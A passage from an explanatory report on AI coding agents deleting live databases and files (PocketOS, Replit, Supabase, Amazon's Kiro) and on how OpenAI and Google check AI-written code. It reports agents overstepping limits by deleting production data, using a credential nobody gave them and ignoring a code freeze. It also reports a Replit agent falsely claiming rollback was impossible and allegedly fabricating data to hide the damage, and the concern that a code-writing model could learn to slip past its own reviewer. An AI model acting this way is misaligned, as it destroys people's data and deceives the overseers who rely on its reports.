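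An unreliable explanation can still help someone find the fault. In the Hacker News thread, vidarh suggested treating such an explanation as an answer to a different question: what in the model's input most likely triggered the behaviour? vidarh argued that models sometimes identify something useful about how a user prompted them, but that the user shouldn't accept it uncritically.

A model's explanation is most useful when it points to something a person can check. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reply to a user after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on their Mac. Claude found the command in the log, which listed three folders to delete and then `~/`, the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm this from the command, but they can't confirm Claude's claim that the agent had included the home directory "accidentally".

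Checking an agent's claim can also show that it is false. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

ServiceNow's article rightly tells companies to demand real session logs, because a model's explanation may have "no causal relationship" to what happened. But elsewhere it says the model understood the rules and could articulate exactly what it had done wrong, apparently relying on that same explanation. ServiceNow also sells a product for supervising agents, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the model didn't fail but everything around it did.

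For PocketOS, the most useful lead in the reply is that staging and production may have shared a volume identifier. Crane or Railway could check this by comparing the identifier in the request with the volumes attached to each environment at the time. Someone with the full log could also replay the session up to the request, using simulated tools, to see how often the model tries to delete the volume. They could then label the volume "production", or remove the rule against guessing, and repeat the test. This would be much closer to the experiments above, and give better evidence about the cause, than asking the model why.

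### The cause without the agent's word

Railway's account establishes the token, the request and the deletion even without the agent's reply. PocketOS's written rules didn't prevent the deletion, whether the model misapplied them or gave them too little weight.

The agent probably did mistake the volume for one that affected only staging. The task was in staging, and wiping the live database would be a strange way to fix a staging login. But this inference comes from the task, and the agent's reply adds little evidence for it. It remains unknown why the agent chose to delete a volume when it could have asked Crane for the right login details.

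## Other reported cases of AI agents deleting live data

Reports of AI agents deleting live data go back at least to July 2025, nine months before PocketOS lost its database, and new ones have appeared since. Four are similar enough to compare with PocketOS, but the evidence for them is uneven. The company that makes the agent has responded publicly in two of the cases, while another comes from a single Reddit post. A fifth reported case, about a Swedish television series, probably had nothing to do with AI.

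### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr (a community for software businesses), was building a web app with an agent from Replit. He had been working with the agent for nine days, and Replit hosted both the app and its database, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent therefore apparently had access to the database from the start.

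Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to cover up what it had done, according to SFist (2025). The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent rather than a lock on the database, in which case it protected the data no better than PocketOS's written safety rules did.

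Lemkin recovered his data using the rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described this feature as covering database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the deletion on X and announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. An agent working on an unfinished version of an app would then use a separate database from the one customers use.

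### Live data mistaken for disposable data

A year later, an agent running Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, destroyed a personal website's live data within ten minutes (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was using the agent to rework some of the site's pages, and had connected it directly to the live database at Supabase, a hosting company, and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

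The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of that structure, and can do so using a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from saved scripts. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated scripts.

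The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the old scripts didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other copies but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov recommends separate test databases and read-only access by default, but doesn't say whether the developer adopted either. The whole account comes from the developer's Reddit post.

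A person asked to approve this command might well have allowed it, because programmers know "diff" as a comparison that changes nothing. To see the danger, they would have had to recognise the address after `--shadow-database-url` as the live database's, just as a reviewer in the PocketOS case would have had to recognise the volume identifier.

In September 2026, an agent made a similar mistake with files. A developer had asked it to repair software for analysing historical stock-options prices, which included rebuilding a test environment. The test folders contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere on the computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them to the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files.

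The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, including its history of earlier versions, beyond recovery. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. SC Media UK does not mention any recovery or later change to the agent or the project. Its account summarises a TechRadar article, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, whose headline names Claude Code as the agent and gives the time as 103 seconds, but includes the word "allegedly". The case is therefore plausible but thinly documented, and the files belonged to a developer's project rather than a service with customers.

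### Amazon's outage and the dispute over senior sign-off

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) places the outage in parts of mainland China. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The sources describe an interruption but no loss of customer data, so this case is less like PocketOS than the others.

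Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, meaning somebody had set the wrong access permissions. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, but Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second one, involving its Amazon Q Developer tool, entirely false.

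Amazon's reply doesn't say whether Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive fix that a badly configured role then allowed. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The role's permissions would have allowed the deletion in each case, but they don't explain the decision to delete the environment. Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

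A second argument, about Amazon's shops, began in March after the company's website and shopping app had been down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind the shops. In the newspaper's article, reposted as *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell says junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

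Amazon denied that such a rule existed. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the company said these engineers did not need senior sign-off. In a second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that none of the recent incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

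Some of the reporting is hard to reconcile with this. Fortune (2026) notes that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about those incidents. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) treats the two rebuttals as a sign that Amazon had moved from informing the public to "coping". It remains unclear whether Treadwell announced a rule that Amazon then dropped, proposed one that never took effect, or meant something narrower than the newspaper understood.

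Amazon did reportedly tighten code review in general. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The reset would apply to all changes to those systems, AI-assisted or not, which is consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI.

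Requiring senior sign-off or a second reviewer for code might not have prevented the Kiro outage if the agent was acting directly on a live environment. Peer review for production access addresses the problem more directly, because a colleague has to agree before a person or an agent gets the power to delete anything. But Amazon describes this measure only briefly and doesn't say whether the colleague reviews each session or only the initial grant of access.

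### A television series that no agent deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about a month before its premiere. Unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"; Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

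TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI was involved. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could recut the season, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027. TV4 is not neutral, but its programme director gave the explanation under her own name, while the claim about an agent came from anonymous sources. The case doesn't belong on a list of AI deletions unless better evidence appears.

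The original version had already spread abroad. In VICE's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) recalled the PocketOS deletion and wrote that "it happened again", although the line under the headline gave TV4's explanation of human error. Tom's Hardware also included TV4's finding, but under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Anyone who compiles incidents from headlines could easily count this one as a deletion by an AI agent.

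### What recurs and what differs

In the PocketOS case and the four others that involved an agent, the agent could access more than its task required. In the Supabase case, the developer gave the agent access to the live database, and Amazon said the fault in its case was a role with the wrong permissions. The PocketOS agent differed from the others because it searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

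Confusion between live and disposable data explains some of the cases but not all. It is the likely cause at PocketOS and fits the Supabase reset and the case of the 48,000 files. It also fits an August report, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy. A clearer label on the live data might have helped in these cases. But at Replit, Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, so it should have left even test data alone.

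Recovery depended on whether a copy survived somewhere the deletion couldn't reach. The developer with the 48,000 deleted files also lost the version history because it was on the same machine. Lemkin had a working rollback, and PocketOS had to wait for a copy that Railway held elsewhere. Whether data can be recovered has little to do with AI, since a person deleted the television edit and the backup still failed.

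In these cases, the agent apparently took the destructive step directly. None of the accounts describes a reviewer who read the agent's code in a pull request and missed the fault, so they are weak evidence for or against code review.

The common features also call for some caution, because they partly reflect which deletions become news. An owner has little reason to write a post about an agent that wipes a test database, or a live one that is restored in ten minutes. Wide access may be just as common in sessions where nothing goes wrong. The reason to think it matters is that an agent with no credentials for a live database can't use them to delete it, and one well-documented case is enough to establish that.

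### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, a security firm that sells protection against them. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records covering September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, the security press and developers' online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand.

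This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. They counted 65 incidents of deletion or destroyed code, including PocketOS, and attributed most of these to coding agents that worked without a confirmation step.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Halamish and Tokarev also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. These may be three companies that lost the same sum in the same way, or one widely repeated story counted three times.

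"Verified" seems to mean that the researchers found a report credible, not that they confirmed it with the people involved. Several of their examples are complaints that users posted on GitHub, including one from a user who said Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive while nobody was watching. The researchers present the two alleged AWS outages as fact and don't mention Amazon's denial. The AI Incident Database handles this dispute better. It lists Amazon's rebuttal next to the news reports and includes "reportedly" in its entry's title.

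The collection also lists PocketOS as having permanently lost some recent data, although Abdelwahab had reported a full recovery a month before it was published. An error about such a well-known case would be reason to doubt the entries on lesser-known ones at least as much.

Cyera sells products called Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection, so it benefits if companies see agents as a large and growing danger. The researchers are open about their method, though, and their collection is still useful as a catalogue of ways agents have reportedly gone wrong. A reader who wants to rely on a particular case can look for the original account.

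The trend is harder to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents in business. Wider use would produce more deletions even if each agent became less error-prone. Journalists and users may also have become quicker to report them. The researchers believe that companies hide many incidents, which is probably right, but this also makes it difficult to tell whether the damage has increased or just the reporting.

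### Why no failure rate follows

Cyera's collection gives a rough, incomplete count of how often agents delete live data by mistake. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often agents had the opportunity to do so. Nobody has published that number, because a session in which an agent fixes a login problem and stops leaves no public record.

The same list of cases could reflect a high or a low risk, depending on how many sessions agents have run with access to live data, and that number is missing. Suppose the 65 deletions in Cyera's collection were all that had occurred. If agents had run a million such sessions, the rate would be one deletion in about 15,000 sessions, and a company running hundreds of sessions a day would have good reason to worry. If they had run a billion, the rate would be one in about 15 million.

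Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also ask companies that had no incident. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which published it as *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported the result under the headline *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

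The gap between two thirds and 47% suggests that the result depends heavily on a survey's respondents and its definition of an incident. Both figures cover much more than deleted databases, including incidents such as exposed data. They also count organisations rather than sessions, so a company with one minor incident in a year counts the same as one with an incident every week.

Even a reliable deletion rate for agents would not show whether they are more dangerous than the people who would otherwise do the work. People delete live data too. TV4 concluded that this had happened to its television series, and antjanlaban, the Railway customer, deleted a production volume shortly before PocketOS's agent did. That loss led only to a short forum thread, while Crane's post drew millions of views. A fair comparison would need records of people and agents doing similar tasks with similar access,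 including the tasks in which no data was deleted.

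## What Brockman and Pichai said, and how news reports tied it to PocketOS

Nobody has published figures on how often agents work on live systems, but AI companies say how much of their code AI writes. In early May 2026, news reports mentioned two such statements alongside the PocketOS deletion. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had said that coding agents had gone from writing 20% of "your code" to 80%. Both men spoke before the deletion, so neither was responding to it.

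### Pichai's 75%

Pichai gave his figure on 22 April at Cloud Next, Google's Las Vegas conference for business customers, two days before PocketOS lost its database. On stage he said "nearly 75%", according to the transcript *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote* (2026). His post on Google's blog, listed on Google's *Featured authors* page as "Cloud Next '26: Momentum and innovation at Google scale", gives the share as 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

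The talk was partly a sales pitch. Pichai told the audience that Google tries to be "customer zero" for its own technology, and the code figure was his first example. He said agents and engineers had finished a complicated code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier, and marketing teams were turning work around 70% faster. He then announced a new platform for managing agents, which Google hoped to sell to the audience. The code figure may well be accurate, but he had a reason to choose an impressive one and he didn't define it. About two minutes earlier, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, had used the same number in an unrelated claim, that nearly 75% of Google Cloud's customers use its AI products.

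Google has given such figures for some time. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 25% in October 2024, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives about 30% for April 2025. Pichai said engineers were now directing groups of agents, whereas Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes the older method as engineers writing prompts for AI to complete. The 25% and the 75% may therefore count rather different things. Semafor also called the time horizons in Pichai's account "pretty impossible to fact-check", and outsiders can't check the percentages either.

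Some reports changed what Pichai said about the engineers. He said they approve the code, but The Decoder wrote that human developers review it. In his sentence, Pichai didn't say how closely anyone reads the code before approving it.

### Brockman's 80%

Brockman spoke at AI Ascent, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's San Francisco event for founders and researchers. Alfred Lin, a Sequoia partner, asked him how startups should build their products when the models keep improving. Brockman advised them to "lean in", because the tools had become so useful. He said that during December, agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code". In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he introduced this claim with "I think" and gave no source for it.

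"Your code" most naturally means the code of the founders in the room, or of programmers generally. Lin did not ask how OpenAI itself uses Codex until after this answer.

A few weeks earlier, Brockman had used the same two numbers to describe what models can do, rather than what people have used them for. In early April, he told the Big Technology podcast that models had gone from being able to do about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). It would be a coincidence if both capability and use had risen from 20% to 80% in the same month. The numbers look more like a description of a sudden change than the result of a count.

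The change was probably real. Brockman told Lin about a systems engineer at OpenAI who had found no use for several successive models. The engineer then gave a newer one the design document for a complicated piece of optimisation and went to bed, planning to hand the work to a team for the following week. By morning the model had written the program, measured where it was slow and improved it. This is one success told by the company's president, but it explains why he was urging founders to change how they worked.

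According to the summary of the talk in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20% to 80%* (2026), Brockman also said that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for all merged code. This remark was specifically about OpenAI, unlike the 80% figure. It concerns accountability and leaves open whether that person has to read the code.

### How "your code" became OpenAI's

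The figure changed as people repeated it. Brockman had described a jump within December, but Sequoia's own description of the video, while keeping "your code", stretched the period from December to April. According to that description, preserved in traeai's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), a saved copy of the video's YouTube page, tools that wrote 20% of your code last December are writing 80% of it now.

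Telecomlive's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* also says the share has risen since December, and refers to "the code base", which suggests there is only one. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*, which reprints the start of a report by the financial news site Benzinga, keeps the rise within a single month and calls the code "developer code". The Next Web, citing Business Insider, called it "the company's code".

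The Next Web's version changes the meaning most, because it turns advice to founders into a disclosure about OpenAI. Its figure may also be too low for the company. The Next Web quotes Brockman as saying "It's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. If he meant OpenAI's code, he was suggesting that AI wrote close to 100% of it, or that nobody there knew the share.

A similar ambiguity had appeared in January. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported engineers' accounts of their own work, but readers could easily take "their code" to mean everything the two companies produce. An engineer who has stopped writing code by hand can truthfully report 100% even if colleagues still write some that way.

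### What the percentage could measure

Suppose the tennis club's agent rebuilds the booking calendar in one pull request of 800 lines. In the same week, the developer writes four small pull requests by hand, totaling 200 lines. AI has written 80% of the new lines but only 20% of the pull requests. If the developer accepted an automatic suggestion in each of the four small ones, AI was involved in 100% of the pull requests.

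All three percentages describe the same week. Counting lines gives a lot of weight to agents, which can produce long programs quickly, and very little to a short change that took a person two days to think through. The one-line script that deletes the wrong bookings would barely affect the total. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume wouldn't appear in any of these counts because it never became part of a codebase.

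Neither Pichai nor Brockman said what his figure measured. The Next Web says Brockman's 80% could mean that AI wrote 80% of the lines, or that it had some part in 80% of the work, which could include suggesting a few words that a programmer then rewrote. The Next Web prefers the second reading because of the remark that it is hard to know what percentage is not written by AI, but that remark would fit equally well if AI were writing nearly everything.

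Other companies' numbers are also hard to compare. Meta expects 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, according to *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI-generated* on the site DevOps.com. Snap has also reported a figure of 65%, but for the share of its new code that AI generates. Semafor wrote that Meta was aiming for "similar levels" to Google's, but Meta could meet its target with a company-wide share well below 75%, because the target doesn't cover the other 35% of engineers.

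EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a lower figure from a survey by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code. The 1,149 respondents, who write code or manage developers, estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This suggests that Google was well ahead of the average, as one would expect of a company that makes its own models. It doesn't show that Google's 75% is too high, because the respondents were estimating for an earlier year and worked at many different companies.

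### The criticism, and what Brockman conceded

The Next Web argues that evidence for AI's effect on productivity is much more disputed than the 80% figure suggests. It cites a February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which 80% of companies using AI reported no measurable effect on productivity, and a 2025 MIT study that found no return from 95% of corporate AI pilots. Neither result is direct evidence of how much code AI writes. A company could have agents write nearly all its code and still earn no more money, for instance because programming wasn't what limited its earnings.

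Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer whom The Next Web also cites, raises a more relevant objection. Lee argues that companies tend to produce such numbers to meet AI adoption targets, and that nobody can audit them independently. A manager who must report a high share of AI-written code will probably choose a generous definition. OpenAI also had a financial motive to report a high share, since it had raised $122 billion in 2026 and was planning a stock market listing that might value it at $1 trillion.

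Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, accepts that AI writes a lot of code but doubts how good it is. In *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*, he repeats a point The Next Web had reported, that code can run and pass its tests without being correct, secure or easy to maintain. The tennis club's booking script is an example.

Marcus is right that the percentage of code written by AI doesn't measure the code's quality, but neither does the percentage written by people, so his objection doesn't show that AI's code is worse. One of Marcus's readers, the chief software architect of a non-profit messaging app, replied that they had been sceptical of AI coding but found it could double or triple the amount of good code they produced. They did this by correcting nearly every proposal the AI made, and worried that less experienced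 developers would not notice the mistakes. A figure for the share of AI-written code would leave out those corrections.

Marcus was pleased to find Brockman "sorta kinda acknowledging" the point, but Brockman had conceded a different weakness, which was failure at "very basic tasks" that people find easy. The Next Web quotes him from the Big Technology interview calling the technology "very jagged", meaning that it is superhuman at some tasks and bad at others. He gave writing code as an example of what it does well, saying "the AI can just do it". He may well agree that passing tests isn't enough, but the quotation doesn't show it.

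Brockman's clearest public admission of a problem with AI-written code came in February 2026, more than two months before the deletion, when he published advice on how OpenAI was reorganising its engineering around agents. gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on that post, quotes him as calling the management of AI-generated code at scale "an emerging problem" that would need new processes to keep quality high. To address code quality, he suggested, among other things, that a human should be accountable for every piece of merged code.

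OpenAI had used similar language before that. At an OpenAI Forum event in December 2025, Chris Nicholson of the company's Global Affairs team introduced a session on building software faster with AI "while keeping humans responsible for every line that ships".

### Figures since April

Both companies have since changed their public claims. In October, Pichai said that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google and that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead, as reported by Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* ("Pichai says measuring AI-written code no longer makes sense"). This is reasonable if the share is approaching 100%, because it would then be a poor measure of whether the company is improving. The 75% may therefore be the last such figure from Google.

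A German report in June, *Google: So sollen Mitarbeiter intern über die eigenen KI-Tools spotten* (2026) ("How employees are said to mock the company's own AI tools"), contrasted the 75% share with reports that staff made fun of those tools. This is weak evidence against the figure, because people can mock a tool and still use it all day.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in November, when Brian Yang, who works there, told the QCon conference in San Francisco that the company had built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that people reviewed the pull requests in batches and that development took six weeks. This claim is easier to interpret than the 80% because it covers all the code in a single product. Yang also listed problems, separating "slop", or poor code, from unsafe actions by agents, and the PocketOS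 deletion belongs to the second group.

### When Brockman spoke

Brockman spoke at a Sequoia Capital event, which the firm's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April, four days before the deletion. The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reported that he spoke on "Thursday", which would be 30 April, six days after the deletion. The transcript also carries that date, but it is when Sequoia posted the video.

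The talk itself supports the earlier date. Brockman asked whether anyone in the audience felt better at writing software than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by 30 April. The release is mentioned in the title of another video on traeai's copy of the YouTube page, which was saved within hours of the talk being posted. OpenAI's president is unlikely to have boasted about the old model a few days after launching its successor. The same page lists talks by Demis Hassabis and Andrej Karpathy, who also appeared at AI Ascent, as posted a day earlier, so Sequoia was evidently releasing its recordings over several days.

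The Next Web also mentions Brockman's late-April appearance on the Knowledge Project podcast, where he made a similar comment about how hard it is to say what AI doesn't write. The episode went online around 22 April, according to its YouTube page, so he made this comment before the deletion too.

### How PocketOS came into the story

By the end of April, Pichai's figure was a week old, Crane's post about the deletion had drawn millions of views, and the video of Brockman's talk had just appeared. JBizNews and Shopifreaks both reported Brockman's figure alongside Pichai's. The Next Web's long criticism of the 80% figure doesn't mention PocketOS.

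NewsBytes, an Indian news site, linked the executives' statements to the loss of PocketOS's database in items published on 1 and 4 May. One of them presented Brockman as stressing human oversight after the deletion, but he had spoken before it. The mistake is easy to understand, since anyone who took the video's date for the date of the talk would have thought he was speaking a week after an agent deleted a company's data, and his remark about human responsibility would have sounded like a response.

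Neither Brockman nor Pichai appears to have said anything publicly about PocketOS. They had no particular reason to, because the agent was Cursor's and the model was Anthropic's. The lesson that the deletion shows why humans must stay responsible for AI-written code came from the news reports that linked their remarks to it. It may still be a good lesson, but it isn't the judgment of two executives who had considered the case. Brockman's rule applies to merged code and Pichai's statement to new code that engineers approve, whereas the agent at PocketOS sent a command straight to Railway.

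Crane drew a lesson about human oversight from his loss, but he wanted confirmation for destructive commands, which is different from code review.

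## How OpenAI and Google describe their own checking of AI-written code

Brockman's February 2026 post asked that a human be accountable for merged code, that reviewers hold AI-written code to at least the same standard as human-written code, and that engineers understand the code they submit. An engineer can be accountable for code without reading it, but understanding it or reviewing it to that standard would normally require reading it.

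In the same month, OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a team that had largely stopped reading its code. Codex had built the team's internal product from nothing in five months. The product came to about a million lines, none written by people, and Codex also produced the tests, documentation and settings. Three engineers, later seven, handled roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. People on the team "may review pull requests, but aren't required to".

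A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, or about 2,300 lines per engineer per day. The total to read was probably larger, because some pull requests must have replaced or removed earlier lines. Reading all of it carefully would have left an engineer little time for anything else.

### What replaced human reading

An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex writes the code and reviews its own work on the engineer's computer. It then asks other agents, some running in the cloud, to review the change, and revises it until they all approve it.

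Codex also tests the running application. For each change, it can start a separate copy, operate it through a browser and read its logs. When it fixes a reported bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. An engineer could watch both videos in less time than it takes to read the code, though Lopopolo doesn't say how often anyone does.

Other checks enforce the structure of the code. Every part of the program belongs to a layer, such as configuration or user interface, and may rely on other layers only in a permitted direction. Linters, programs that check code against fixed rules without running it, reject code that breaks this order. Their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the problem. The engineers also turn review comments and users' bug reports into further rules or documentation.

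These rules keep a large codebase tidy, but the tennis club's script could follow all of them and still contain its mistake. A good test would catch the mistake, but Codex also writes the tests in this project, and an agent that has misunderstood a task could write a test that checks for the wrong result.

An agent can escalate to a person when a change needs human judgment, and otherwise it often merges the change itself. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the agent recognises when it needs human judgment or how often it escalates. Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change.

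Lopopolo defends the policy by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. The argument also depends on the kind of fault. A team can correct a misplaced button within minutes, but PocketOS could not recover its deleted database until Railway found a copy.

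Codex also copies the patterns it finds in the codebase, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up "AI slop" and couldn't keep up. Background agents now look for code that departs from a set of written principles and open pull requests to correct it. According to Lopopolo, a person can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

### Accountability without reading

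This team is a small part of OpenAI, and it banned handwritten code as an experiment. Its product was an internal test version used by hundreds of people at the company and some outside testers. Lopopolo warns that the agents' independence depends on tools made for this one codebase, and that others shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment. He also doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

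Elsewhere at OpenAI, at least some engineers review what Codex produces. In OpenAI's *Event Replay*, a recording from December 2025, Aaron Friel, who works on the company's internal developer tools, described starting several Codex tasks during the day and reviewing the results later. He didn't say how closely he reads the code.

Lopopolo's team could meet Brockman's rule on accountability without reading the code, because the engineer who gave Codex a task can answer for the result. It is less clear who would answer for a pull request that a background agent opened by itself and that merged automatically, and Lopopolo doesn't name anyone.

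The rule that authors must understand what they submit is harder to reconcile with the project. An engineer may understand a feature in the sense of knowing what it should do and having watched it work. But the tennis club's developer also understood the job, and the script still deletes the wrong bookings. If the rule means understanding the code, a team that accepts changes without reading them isn't following it. Brockman may have been willing to make an exception for an experiment, or may have meant something looser by "understand". Lopopolo's account doesn't mention the rule.

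### Codex as OpenAI's reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that a version of Codex trained for code review automatically reviews every pull request at OpenAI. It can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas many earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. In OpenAI's evaluation, these abilities helped it find more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms.

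The reviewer is meant to stay quiet unless a comment is likely to be worth an engineer's time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a review comment has a 50% chance of being right and would save an hour of repairs if it is. It takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 20 if it is wrong. Its expected value is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. If the chance of being right is only 20%, the expected value is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. A fault that could erase a season's bookings is worth mentioning even on a faint suspicion, because catching it would prevent so much damage.

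Engineers are more likely to use a reviewer that rarely interrupts them. Such a reviewer will sometimes leave out a correct warning, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that the code is sound. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

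Trębacz and colleagues describe the reviewer as similarly effective on human-written code and code by Codex. The gap may only mean that people who hand a task to an agent are less inclined to act on comments. But in a separate test on faults people had already confirmed, the reviewer also found more of them in human-written code, so it may be somewhat weaker on code by Codex.

The same model writes the code and reviews it, so it may miss the same faults both times. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model might learn to write code that gets past its own review. They have no direct way to measure this, so they watch whether the reviewer keeps making useful findings in Codex's code as often as in code written by people.

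*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee. It describes this as a future risk, but in a talk with the same title, Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the AI's review as verification. Trębacz also recalled thinking a Codex comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right. Anyone who checks the AI reviewer properly may therefore save little time by using it.

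OpenAI's engineers have more and more changes to check. Romain Huet, who leads the company's work with outside developers, said at the same OpenAI event as Friel that engineers who used Codex produced 70% more pull requests on average. He stressed that these were real features that reached production. Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses an OpenAI post, reports that by July 2026 the weekly total had more than doubled since the fourth quarter. The post advises teams to write short rules for the AI reviewer, such as a warning against changes that would break other programs, so that reviewers don't become a bottleneck. Unless OpenAI's engineers also doubled the time they spend reading code, people now read a smaller share of it or read it faster.

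OpenAI now relies mostly on a second agent, instead of a person, to approve an agent's requests to run commands outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### The path of a change at Google

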